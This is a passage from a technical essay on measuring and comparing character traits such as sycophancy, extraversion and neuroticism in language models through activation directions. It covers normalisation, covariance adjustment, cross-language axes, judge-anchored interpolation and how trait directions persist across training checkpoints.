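The simplest fixes divide the score by a length, which cancels the constant $g$. The table shows their effect on the toy model's three average activations. Tripling the activations triples the raw projections but leaves the last three rows unchanged.

| Score | Candid | Default | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Projection after tripling all activations | 8.4 | 12.6 | 23.4 |
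| Cosine of activation and direction | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Projection divided by the default state's length | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| Dot product divided by the direction's squared length | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.56 |

The cosine treats all activations as having the same length, which assumes that length carries no information about the trait. In the toy model, the sycophantic average is more than twice as long as the candid one. Ignoring this difference moves the default state from 28% to about 55% of the way between the two. The cosine is also still measured from the origin. All three averages lie in roughly the same direction from there, so even the candid responses have a cosine of 0.81.

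A few residual-stream coordinates with very large values can also dominate the cosine between two directions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in a Qwen model and a model derived from it. The raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across eight rounds, each leaving out a different group of prompts. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model before taking cosines. This is reasonable for two models with a shared origin, but the result depends on the basis, so the method can't align models with different bases.

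Dividing a raw score by the typical length of a model's activations expresses it as a fraction of that length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets steering strengths this way and describes the fraction as meaning the same thing at every layer and in every model. That would be true only if a trait took up the same share of the activation in each model.

Sadeghi and Becker's measurements are hard to reconcile with this. They found that a typical deviation in one dimension is about 1% of the activation's length in Llama and about 0.2% in Gemma. A push equal to 10% of the activation's length disturbed Gemma's predictions on unrelated text about 100 times as much as the other models', so they used 1% for Gemma. A small test on a personal blog also suggests that models need pushes of different sizes. In *Same recipe, different curves*, bamdad made text more formal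 and got the strongest coherent effect with a push of about 5.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 20% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Dividing by each activation's own length often gives nearly the same result as dividing by one average for the whole model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, after the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of the lengths was 2% to 8% of their mean. For Gemma-2-2B it was 5% to 13%. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) also found more variation in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, and attributes it to Gemma applying normalization after a layer's computation. Lengths depended strongly on a token's position in the prompt but were nearly constant across generated tokens, which is a reason to score responses instead of prompts.

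**Squared length of the direction.** Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, divide the dot product by $\lVert v\rVert^2$. With $m^+$ and $m^-$ for the average activations with and without the trait, $v = m^+ - m^-$, and the distance between the two averages becomes

$$\frac{(m^+ - m^-)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2} = 1$$

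The unit is now the contrast that the extraction instructions produced. Karny and colleagues wanted to compare six traits within Llama-3.1-8B, and they tested the scores on system prompts written to express each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores rose almost linearly with the level ($R^2 \geq 0.90$ for every trait). This is good evidence that such a score can track a trait within one model, but it doesn't show that the unit is the same in a second model.

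Rescaling each model's scores from 0 (instructed to show little of the trait) to 1 (instructed to show a lot) makes them comparable only if the instructions change the trait by the same amount in both models. Suppose the trait is sycophancy, and the instructions raise a judge's rating from 10 to 90 in model A but only from 10 to 50 in model B. If the activations follow the ratings exactly and both models have a default rating of 30, A's default score is 0.25 and B's is 0.5. B looks twice as sycophantic as A, despite having the same default rating, because it is worse at acting sycophantic when instructed to.

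### Standardizing over a set of prompts

Instead of a length, one can use a fixed set of reference prompts to define both the unit and the zero. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses the formula

$$z = \frac{u\cdot(a - \bar h)}{\sigma}$$

where $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar h$ is the average activation over the reference prompts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their projections. If an auditor applies it to several models, each model's scores on the reference prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and rotation and scaling no longer matter.

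Standardizing scores within each model assumes that the prompts bring out the same average level and spread of the trait in every model. If one model flatters users more on all the prompts, standardizing removes that difference, as it would for questionnaire scores. An auditor could still learn which prompts make a model more sycophantic than it usually is.

The zero point also depends on which prompts the auditor chooses. For each of four models, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in one collection. With the same models and directions, those thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful requests in a second collection, which scored lower overall.

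### Adjusting for covariance

The activation spaces of two separately trained models may differ by more than a rotation and a change of scale. For example, a property unrelated to the trait may affect the score in one model and not in the other. A shear, which adds a multiple of one coordinate to another, is a simple transformation that can cause this.

Take a model whose activations have two numbers, $x$ for sycophancy and $y$ for formality. Its low state is (0, 0), its high state is (4, 0) and its default state is (1, 3). The direction from low to high is $v = (4, 0)$. With $d = (1, 3)$ for the difference between the default and low states, the default's position is

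$$p = \frac{d\cdot v}{v\cdot v} = \frac{1\times 4 + 3\times 0}{4\times 4} = 0.25$$

A second model holds the same information, but its first number is $x' = x + y$. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers $x$. The low and high states stay where they were, because their second number is 0. The default state becomes (4, 3), and its position is 16/16 = 1.0, which makes it look as sycophantic as the high state.

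Unlike a rotation, a shear of the residual stream can't be offset by adjusting the weights to keep the model's output the same, because it changes lengths and therefore affects the normalization. Shears can be offset inside an attention head, the component of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Li and Shen show that multiplying the weights that produce a head's value vectors by any invertible matrix, which includes a shear, has no effect on the output if the next weights undo it. For the residual stream, the shear example describes a possible difference between separately trained models.

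The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary, separately and together, among activations in the same state. The adjusted position is

$$p_\Sigma = \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

In the first model, let $\Sigma$ be the identity matrix, which means that the two numbers have variance 1 and vary independently. The formula then reduces to the earlier one and gives 0.25. In the second model, the first number carries the variation of both, so its variance is 2 and its covariance with the second number is 1:

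$$\Sigma' = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma'^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma'^{-1}v' = \begin{pmatrix}4\\ -4\end{pmatrix}$$

The default state (4, 3) scores 4×4 − 4×3 = 4 and the high state scores 16, so the position is again 0.25. The weights 4 and −4 subtract the second number from the first, which undoes the shear.

The same holds for any invertible matrix $A$. If activations change from $x$ to $Ax$, then $d$ becomes $Ad$, $v$ becomes $Av$ and $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The numerator is then

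$$(Ad)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Av) = d^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A v = d^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$$

and the denominator cancels in the same way. The adjusted position therefore survives rotation, scaling and shear alike.

However, the adjusted position can be wrong even though the adjustment guarantees that it is the same in both models. If $x$ and $y$ had started with a correlation of 0.5, the adjusted position would have been −0.125 in both models. The result depends on what varied in the texts used to estimate the covariance, so the auditor should at least use the same texts for both models.

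Activations usually have more dimensions than the auditor has examples, in which case $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker replace it with $\Sigma + \lambda I$, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the variance of every coordinate but weakens the protection against shear. Their best probes had $\lambda$ close to the average variance per dimension. With that setting, the default state in the example has a position of 0.25 before the shear and 0.70 after it, so the adjustment removes less than half of the error caused by the shear.

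Adjustment can still greatly improve how well a score detects a concept. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment, which are not character traits but allow the same comparison. With the best adjustment, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 in all three models. With the plain difference between averages, as in the standard persona-vector recipe, it was as high as 0.89 in the other models but only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment in Gemma. An auditor using the plain recipe would have had a useful score in one model and a nearly useless one in another. Steering with Gemma's plain directions still changed its behavior, so success in a steering test doesn't guarantee a reliable score.

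### One model in 31 languages

Comparing a model with itself across languages keeps its weights and coordinates fixed, so any mismatch must come from how the model processes the texts. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. They followed Lu and colleagues' procedure with 30 roles and 50 questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated.

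The other languages' axes pointed in different directions from the English axis, with cosine similarities to it ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaging 0.743. Two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969. Extraction was noisier in Swahili, but two Swahili runs still had a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains only a small part of the gap.

Repeating the extraction is worthwhile in any such comparison. On Mistral-7B, bamdad's repeated extractions of a formality direction had cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69 with one another, so there was no stable direction to compare.

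A low cosine doesn't prove that the axes stand for different things. Yoo and colleagues also looked for the vocabulary words that best matched each axis. In 30 of the 31 languages, all but Chinese, the top match was one of five similar nouns, most often "recommendations" or "policies". The axes may therefore share a core meaning while differing in much else.

The unit of measurement also differed between languages. The axis from the default state to the average role-played character had a length of 23.17 in English and 28.25 in Chinese. It was generally shorter in languages with less text on the web, and its length had a correlation of 0.904 with a language's share of a large web archive. Part of the reason is overall activation size, since the average activation length ranged from 123.2 in Greek to 183.8 in Chinese. But dividing the axis length by the average activation length only reduced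 the correlation to 0.820.

The judge had accepted only 38% of role-played responses in low-resource languages, compared with 82% in high-resource ones, but the pattern barely changed when the researchers used all the responses. They found the same trends in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

Yoo and colleagues examined the zero point using a threshold from Lu and colleagues, who proposed stopping a model from drifting out of character by raising any projection that falls below it. The threshold is the 25th percentile of the projections in a set of English calibration conversations. Yoo and colleagues projected each language's default state onto the English axis at the eight layers where this intervention works best. On average over these layers, only the English default state was above the threshold. In the other 30 languages, the intervention would alter the model's ordinary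 answers.

Direction, unit and position did not vary together across languages. Chinese had the longest axis of any language, and its default state was closer to the Assistant end of the English axis than that of any other language except English. But the Chinese axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language.

The researchers suggest that the default states of low-resource languages are closer to role-play, which would be a real difference in character. But the language itself could also lower the projections. If Swahili text shifts activations in a direction that partly overlaps with the English axis, the score can fall even when the model's character is the same, much as formality affected the sycophancy score in the shear example. We can't tell these explanations apart from the projections alone, so we would also need to rate the model's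 behavior in each language.

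## Calibrating internal scores against shared behavioral anchors

A judge can rate text from Qwen and Llama in the same way, so its scale doesn't depend on any model's coordinates. The auditor can instruct each model to show a lot of a trait and then very little of it, have one judge rate all the responses, and record each model's average activation in each condition. These two states serve as the model's behavioral anchors. Its default state should lie between them in activation space, and the auditor can use the anchors' ratings to convert that position into a score on the judge's scale. This resembles the use of anchoring vignettes, with states of the model in place of fictional characters.

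### Interpolating between two anchors

Ma and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, which produced the rescaled internal scores for extraversion in the first section. Applying it to one model and one trait takes six steps.

1. Write three instructions: one that promotes the trait, one that suppresses it and one that is neutral. For extraversion, the model might have to answer as an outgoing, energetic persona or as a reserved one.
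2. Have the model answer the same open questions under each instruction. One of the extraversion questions asks how it would spend a free evening.
3. Have a judge (GPT-4.1-mini) rate the responses to the promoting and suppressing instructions from 0 to 100. Its average ratings are $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$. The judge doesn't rate the neutral responses.
4. Average the model's activations over the responses in each condition, which gives $\bar h_{\text{pos}}$, $\bar h_{\text{neg}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{neu}}$. The neutral average represents the default state.
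5. Project the neutral state onto the line between the anchors to find its position $c$, which is 0 at the low anchor and 1 at the high anchor. Replace any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.
6. Go the same fraction of the way from the low rating to the high rating.

The last two steps use these formulas:

$$c = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{neu}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}})\cdot(\bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}})}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}}\rVert^2}, \qquad \hat s = s_{\text{neg}} + c\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}})$$

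The toy model's default state is 28% of the way from its candid average to its sycophantic average. If the judge rates the candid responses 10 and the sycophantic ones 90, the model's score is 10 + 0.28 × 80 = 32.4. Rotating or scaling the activations would not change this score because both cancel in $c$.

The second formula also corrects the mismatch in the previous section's example, where models A and B had positions of 0.25 and 0.5 despite having the same default rating of 30. With this formula, A scores 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30 and B scores 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30.

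### Equal scores with different ceilings

Now suppose that A's anchors have ratings of 10 and 90 and its default state has a position of 0.4. B's anchors have ratings of 10 and 50, and its default state has a position of 0.8. The scores are again equal:

$$10 + 0.4 \times 80 = 42, \qquad 10 + 0.8 \times 40 = 42$$

If rated behavior rises in a straight line between the anchors, the judge would rate both models' ordinary responses 42 on average. But instructions can raise A's sycophancy by another 48 points and B's by only 8, so a user who asks for flattery will get far more of it from A. Pharmacologists similarly distinguish a drug's potency (how small a dose has an effect) from its efficacy (the largest effect it can have). *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) applies these terms to steering and warns that a single ratio of effects can't identify both. An auditor should therefore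 report the anchors' ratings alongside the interpolated score.

Why B stops at 50 also matters. B might flatter mildly every time, or it might flatter heavily half the time (rated 90) and refuse the other half (rated 10). In the second case, the high anchor averages flattering and refusing activations, so the line between the anchors partly tracks refusal. The usual extraction recipe filters out refusals, but Ma and colleagues' algorithm has no filtering step. If a model always refuses, it has no high anchor, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classes the trait as intractable for that model.

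A model's ceiling for a trait also depends on the steering method, so a model that seems unable to show a trait under one method may show it under another. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward an "evil" persona as far as possible while a judge still rated its text at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. The evil rating reached 3.3 with an ordinary trait direction and 71.5 with a small neural network trained to adjust the activations.

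If the relationship is linear, the ceiling doesn't affect the default state's score. If the auditor raised B's high anchor from 50 to 90, the distance between the anchors would double and B's position would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, which gives 42 again. If the relationship is curved, the score would depend on which anchors the auditor obtained, and two models with different ceilings could get different scores for the same behavior.

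### Stability across prompts

The extraversion results in the first section come from a larger experiment that covered all the Big Five traits and a third model, Mistral-7B. Ma and colleagues also used ten more prompt sets besides the ten with reworded items or different questions. Some of these reworded the instructions for the open questions, and the others added a line to the questionnaires asking the model to answer with a consistent personality.

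Interpolation had the smallest standard deviation in all 30 comparisons, which covered three models, five traits and two kinds of variation. Its standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 5.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 24.9 for direct judging of open answers and 1.8 to 18.1 for the questionnaires. Interpolation helped most where direct judging was least reliable. When the questions changed, Mistral's extraversion score was 37.0 ± 24.9 with direct judging and 60.2 ± 5.9 with interpolation. For Qwen's agreeableness, the standard deviations were almost identical, at 0.69 with direct judging and 0.68 with interpolation.

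Part of this stability comes from the formula, which can't give a score outside the range of the anchors. Ma and colleagues published Qwen's anchors, from which the positions can be calculated. The last column gives the direct ratings from the main experiment.

| Trait | Low anchor | High anchor | Midpoint | Position | Interpolated score | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.5 | 98.0 | 83.8 | 0.49 | 83.4 | 82.5 |
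| Conscientiousness | 74.0 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 0.54 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Extraversion | 15.0 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 0.46 | 42.9 | 58.8 |
| Agreeableness | 80.5 | 98.5 | 89.5 | 0.72 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| Neuroticism | 14.0 | 64.5 | 39.3 | 0.45 | 36.6 | 28.8 |

Even when instructed to be disagreeable, Qwen scored 80.5 for agreeableness. Its score could therefore vary by only 18 points, so an error of 0.1 in the position would change it by 1.8.

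The activations improved these scores only slightly. The interpolated scores differ from the direct ratings by 5.5 points on average, compared with 6.6 points for the midpoint of the two anchors, which requires no activations. For every trait, the midpoint is within 4 points of the interpolated score.

A change of language provides better evidence for the method. When Ma and colleagues switched Qwen's prompts from English to Chinese, the low anchor for extraversion rose from 15.0 to 20.5, while the default state's position fell from 0.46 to 0.41. These changes nearly canceled, so the final score moved by less than 0.4 points. The same was true of the other four traits. We would expect this if the anchor had moved along a straight line. However, the anchors moved by at most about 6 points, so this tests only a short stretch of that line.

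### Validity and the neuroticism gap

To test validity, Ma and colleagues compared their scores with those from the other methods. Across the five traits, the internal scores correlated with the direct ratings at 0.95 for Qwen and 0.99 for Llama. These correlations can't show that the method captures differences between models, because each one compares traits within a single model. Most chatbots come across as agreeable and not very neurotic, so almost any two profiles will be similar. The published averages imply that Qwen's internal scores correlate more strongly with Llama's direct ratings (0.98) than with its own. Llama's internal scores correlate only slightly more strongly with its own ratings (0.99) than with Qwen's (0.97).

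The individual scores are more revealing, especially for neuroticism:

| Model | Direct rating | Interpolated score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.06 ± 3.10 | 32.07 ± 1.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2 ± 5.0 | 35.2 ± 1.4 |

If rated behavior rose in a straight line between the anchors, interpolation and direct rating would agree apart from noise. For Llama they differ by 20 points, more than six times the standard deviation of the direct ratings. Interpolation also makes the models look more alike, with scores that span 4 points, compared with 17 for the direct ratings.

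Qwen's default state is 45% of the way from the calm anchor to the anxious one in activation space, but its direct rating is only 29% of the way between the anchors' ratings. For extraversion, the rating is higher than the position in activation space, at 72% compared with 46%, although that rating varied a lot between prompt sets. A single correction for all traits would therefore not work.

An interpolated score of 32 is supposed to mean that the judge would rate the model's behavior 32, but the judge rated Llama's answers 12. One could still argue that the higher number is right because Llama has an anxious disposition that its answers don't show, but this would require other evidence of the disposition. For example, Llama might become more anxious under pressure than other models with a direct rating of 12.

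A more likely explanation is that behavior doesn't change at a constant rate along the line. Ma and colleagues' mathematical justification for linearity assumes that the trait score is nearly linear around a typical activation. The error they allow for grows with the square of the distance from that activation, so tripling the distance could make the error nine times as large. The assumption is reasonable for small changes, but it gives little reason to expect linearity between two anchors that the instructions deliberately push far apart.

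Steering experiments have found several shapes for the curve relating steering strength to behavior. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a judge checked texts for a concept such as joy, and the share of texts containing it mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the steering grew stronger. Such a curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so a model's internal score could move much of the way toward its anxious anchor before its answers sounded anxious, which would produce a gap like Llama's.

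The response to steering is sometimes close to linear. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward five moral concerns, and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in each response. But the slope for authority was less than a fifth of the slope for care. *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering changed questionnaire scores roughly linearly, except that conscientiousness scores leveled off, perhaps because training had already made the model conscientious.

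Other traits don't change in a consistent direction as steering gets stronger. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), moderate steering toward tool use made the model perform worse, while strong steering switched it to a qualitatively different behavior. Steering toward persistence suppressed the model's usual behavior without replacing it. Probe quality didn't predict which traits would respond smoothly, so an auditor has to check how each trait responds across steering strengths.

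### A default state off the line

Even if behavior were perfectly linear, interpolation could misplace the default state, because it ignores how far that state is from the line between the anchors. Both anchors come from role-play and the default state does not. Suppose a model's activations hold two numbers, one for neuroticism and one for how much the model is playing a character. Its default state is (0, 0), its calm persona is (0, 5) and its anxious persona is (4, 3). The calm persona is no calmer than the default, since the model was already calm. But the default state's position is

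$$c = \frac{(0,-5)\cdot(4,-2)}{4^2 + 2^2} = \frac{10}{20} = 0.5$$

If the calm and anxious personas have ratings of 12 and 60, the model scores 36 instead of 12.

The position is exactly 0.5 because both personas are at a distance of 5 from the default state, and any point equally far from two anchors projects onto the midpoint between them. If two instructions change a model's activations by similar amounts, the model's score will therefore be close to the midpoint whatever its character. Four of Qwen's five positions are between 0.45 and 0.54, which this effect could explain, though the default state could also really be near the middle.

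Lu and colleagues give some reason to expect that role-play causes a shift. They identified the main dimensions along which their role-played characters differed. The model's default state was intermediate on most of these dimensions but at the extreme on the most important one, which they interpret as similarity to the Assistant. An instruction to play any character, calm or anxious, would probably move the model away from that extreme.

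In their January 2026 preprint, Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the default state may not lie near the line. They said they limit the position to the range from 0 to 1 and average over prompt sets, and they suggested using more anchors in future. The version published in July omits this discussion. Neither safeguard would help in the example above, because the position is already 0.5 and every role-play instruction could cause the same shift. Measuring the distance from the default state to the line is a more direct check. In the example, this distance is about 4.5, as large as the distance between the anchors, so an auditor should distrust the score.

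Limiting the position also discards information. If a model is calmer by default than when it plays a calm persona, its position should be negative, but the method gives it the low anchor's score. When two models are both beyond the end of their lines, their scores don't reflect how far beyond each one is. The limit can also make the scores look steadier, since positions of −0.2 and −0.1 both become 0.

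### The judge, the questions and the trait

The method also needs a judge that treats all models alike, because the judge's ratings of the anchors set the unit and zero of the scale. Suppose the judge favors model B's polite style and rates all its responses 10 points too high for agreeableness. Both anchors rise by 10 points, the position stays the same, and B's final score is 10 points too high. Ma and colleagues reply that the judge only rates the anchors, while the position comes from the activations, but using the activations doesn't reduce this error. They also suggest adding more judges and checking them against human ratings, which would help if the judges don't all share the same preferences.

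The questions can also cause problems, since several of those for extraversion ask about parties, weekends and making friends in a new city. A chatbot has no social life, so its default answer may be a disclaimer or a made-up experience, and the judge has to rate how extraverted either one is. The January preprint acknowledges that even scores that are stable across the tested prompts can measure a trait incompletely if those prompts cover too little of it.

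Finally, calibration doesn't show that two models' directions represent the same trait. When Ma and colleagues extracted the extraversion direction with differently worded prompts, the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.58 between extraversion and assertiveness. The line between the anchors may therefore track assertiveness more in one model than in another, even if the judge rates only extraversion and both scores are in the judge's units.

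### Own responses and identical texts

Ma and colleagues build each model's anchors from text that the model wrote. An auditor could instead collect one set of flattering responses and one set of candid ones, then run the same texts through every model. The judge would rate each text once, so it couldn't favor a particular model's style, and no model could spoil the high anchor by refusing.

A model can recognize flattery without being inclined to flatter. Even a blunt assistant has to process flattering text when a user pastes in an email and asks whether it sounds sincere. Anchors from identical texts may therefore measure how a model recognizes a trait in text rather than how strongly it tends to show that trait.

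According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, but that the directions for the current speaker's emotion overlap with directions extracted from third-person stories. If the same is true of sycophancy, a story about a flatterer would raise the internal score of a model that never flatters anyone.

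Reading the activations just before the model replies doesn't fully solve this problem. *The Pain Axis* (2026) used this method in 25 models to study how models represent harm to themselves, and concluded that these activations alone can't separate the model's own pain from the pain of whoever speaks next. Similarly, if an instruction asks for a sycophantic character, the score before the reply may describe that character rather than the model.

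The same text is also not equally familiar to every model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models predict the next token with more certainty in text they wrote themselves than in text by other models, even when all of them play the same pirate or scientist. If Llama wrote the anchor texts, Llama would be reading its own text but Qwen would not. If a human or a third model wrote them, neither would be reading its own text, but each model's default state would still come from its own responses. Any shift in activations caused by reading another writer's text would then affect the anchors but not the default state, and its size could differ between models.

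Each model's own responses are better for comparing behavior, although they don't remove the problem completely, because a model also processes each word after writing it. Identical texts are more useful for checking whether two directions stand for the same trait. They could show, for example, that Qwen's direction separates flattering texts from candid ones while Llama's separates warm texts from cold ones.

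### Fitting a curve instead of a line

Two anchors can't reveal a bend, because a straight line always fits two points exactly. An auditor who wants to avoid assuming linearity can use instructions of several strengths, measure the internal score and the judge's rating for each, and fit a separate curve for each model. Suppose one model gives these results:

| Position between the anchors | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
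|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 10 | 12 | 20 | 60 | 90 |

A default state at 0.4 scores 42 on the straight line between the end points. On the curve, it falls between points rated 12 and 20, and interpolating gives 16.8. The scatter around each model's curve also shows how well the internal score predicts behavior in that model.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used graded instructions of this kind for an interface that shows people a chatbot's likely character before they talk to it. For each of eight traits, another language model wrote 25 system prompts, five at each level from 1 to 5. The researchers scored each prompt by projecting Llama-3.2-3B's activation at its last token onto the trait direction, then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the requested levels. The line explained 73% to 90% of the variation for empathy, sociality,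 formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the layer with the best fit.

These lines relate the score to the level that the prompt requested, so they don't yet calibrate it against behavior. A model may score high on toxicity because the prompt requests it, and then politely decline. Shorter prompts also gave more extreme scores for equivalent content. In their later study of Llama-3.1-8B, Karny and colleagues had three people rate a sample of 60 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, and the ratings differed from the requested levels by about one point on average. The prompts therefore expressed roughly the intended levels, but these ratings don't measure how strongly the model's replies did. To calibrate against behavior, the auditor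 would need a judge to rate the replies, and would then use those ratings instead of the requested levels.

Jin and colleagues used judged replies to calibrate the strength of their trained steering network rather than an internal score. For each of three models and seven traits, they measured the judge's average rating at 13 strengths and fitted a non-decreasing curve. They then read off the strengths that should produce ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and tested each on ten new questions. The table shows the resulting ratings for sycophancy, with the strengths in brackets.

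| Requested rating | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27.6 (0.38) | 37.1 (1.11) | 33.0 (0.30) |
| 60 | 65.4 (0.54) | 56.3 (1.49) | 58.0 (0.85) |
| 80 | 80.8 (0.74) | 80.5 (2.20) | 82.9 (1.27) |

Qwen needed two to three times the strength Llama did, so comparing the strengths directly would have been misleading. After calibration, the three models were within about 2.5 points of one another at a requested rating of 80, but almost 10 points apart at 40. Across all seven traits, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, and the largest errors were over 18. If calibrated internal scores have errors of similar size, a five-point gap between two models would be weak evidence that they differ.

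The average error also covers only the ratings that the researchers could reach. Of the 28 combinations of trait and requested rating, 22 were within the range of Llama's curves, 20 within Qwen's and 14 within Gemma's. The rest were out of reach either because steering wasn't effective enough or because the model already showed too much of the trait without it. Training the steering network further can also change the curves. After Jin and colleagues did this for Qwen, the strength needed for a sycophancy rating of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, so they had to measure the curve again.

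The auditor also builds a curve for internal scores from states produced with instructions. To check whether the default state follows that curve, the auditor can have the judge rate the default responses and compare the result with the curve's prediction. For Llama, this comparison reveals the 20-point gap in neuroticism.

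## Using one trait direction across checkpoints of the same model

An auditor may want to compare a model with an earlier version, such as one from before the developer trained it to be friendlier. Checkpoints of the same model usually have the same width, so the auditor can project the later model's activations directly onto a trait direction from the earlier one. But the score is meaningful only if training left the coordinates roughly unchanged.

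### Why coordinates tend to survive training

A model's coordinates come from its random starting weights, and each layer learns to work with what the other layers write to the residual stream. Further training could rotate the whole stream only by changing nearly all the weights together. The rotated model would produce the same outputs, so the rotation would not lower the training loss. Weight changes also carry over between related models. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues that express a Big Five trait. Adding the resulting weight changes to other models built on Llama-3.1-8B, including a Korean one, changed their personality too.

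However, training can move a trait to a new direction, so the auditor has to check, and the experimental evidence is mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on base models, which only continue text, and on the assistants that developers made from them by post-training. At the tokens of the text, moving a probe from one version to the other reduced the gap between the two classes only slightly, by an average of at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth. Results were less stable at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even probes trained on the post-trained model worked less well there than the base model's probes had on the base model.

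*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found much faster decay, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant shift, restored the probes in all nine cases. However, if an auditor fits the map by least squares on the same texts in both versions, the constant shift makes their average activations match, which hides any overall change in the trait score on those texts.

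Steering vectors can also fail to transfer between closely related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's mathematics, then swapped them between models of the same family. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model's vectors gave the instruction-tuned model 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors; in Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 74%. Vectors from Qwen's math-specialized version made the instruction-tuned model worse.

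The earlier model may not have a usable direction. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared directions for the use of analogies in base and instruction-tuned models. It concluded that steering reinforces something already intact in Qwen's base model, whereas in Gemma it amplifies something that instruction tuning built.

A probe's design also affects how well it works on later checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early OLMo-3 checkpoints to predict task performance. One design kept an AUROC of about 0.75 up to the last checkpoint, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

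### Trait directions during OLMo-3's pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about character. They tried to extract directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of training text. Extraction first succeeded after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model couldn't write coherent text that expressed the traits, so the directions may have formed earlier. The traits developed at different rates. Steering toward evil was close to full strength almost immediately, while steering toward humor still had little effect at the end of pretraining.

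The researchers then used the directions from the base checkpoints to steer the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Even very early directions worked, even though the earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining. Later directions generally had a stronger effect. The direction changed most early on and then settled, and directions from neighboring checkpoints were always fairly similar.

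To make the pushes comparable, Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled them to the model being steered:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of that model's activations at layer $\ell$, so $c = 0.5$ means a push half as long as a typical activation. For OLMo-3's base checkpoints, they used 0.5 for three of the traits and 0.3 for humor. They chose the coefficients to keep the text coherent and tuned them again for the finished assistants.

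Adding a vector of the right length could change behavior whatever its direction, so the researchers also tried random directions and directions from data with shuffled labels. Both had almost no effect, while the real directions had effects three to ten times as large. These controls covered steering a checkpoint with its own direction, so they don't directly test whether an early direction's effect on the finished assistant is equally specific to that direction.

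Post-training changed how strongly the model responded to steering. Steering toward impoliteness became somewhat less effective when the developers trained the model on example answers. Steering toward evil and sycophancy became somewhat less effective only at the next stage, when they trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The same direction can therefore affect behavior differently at each checkpoint, even if it still represents the same trait.

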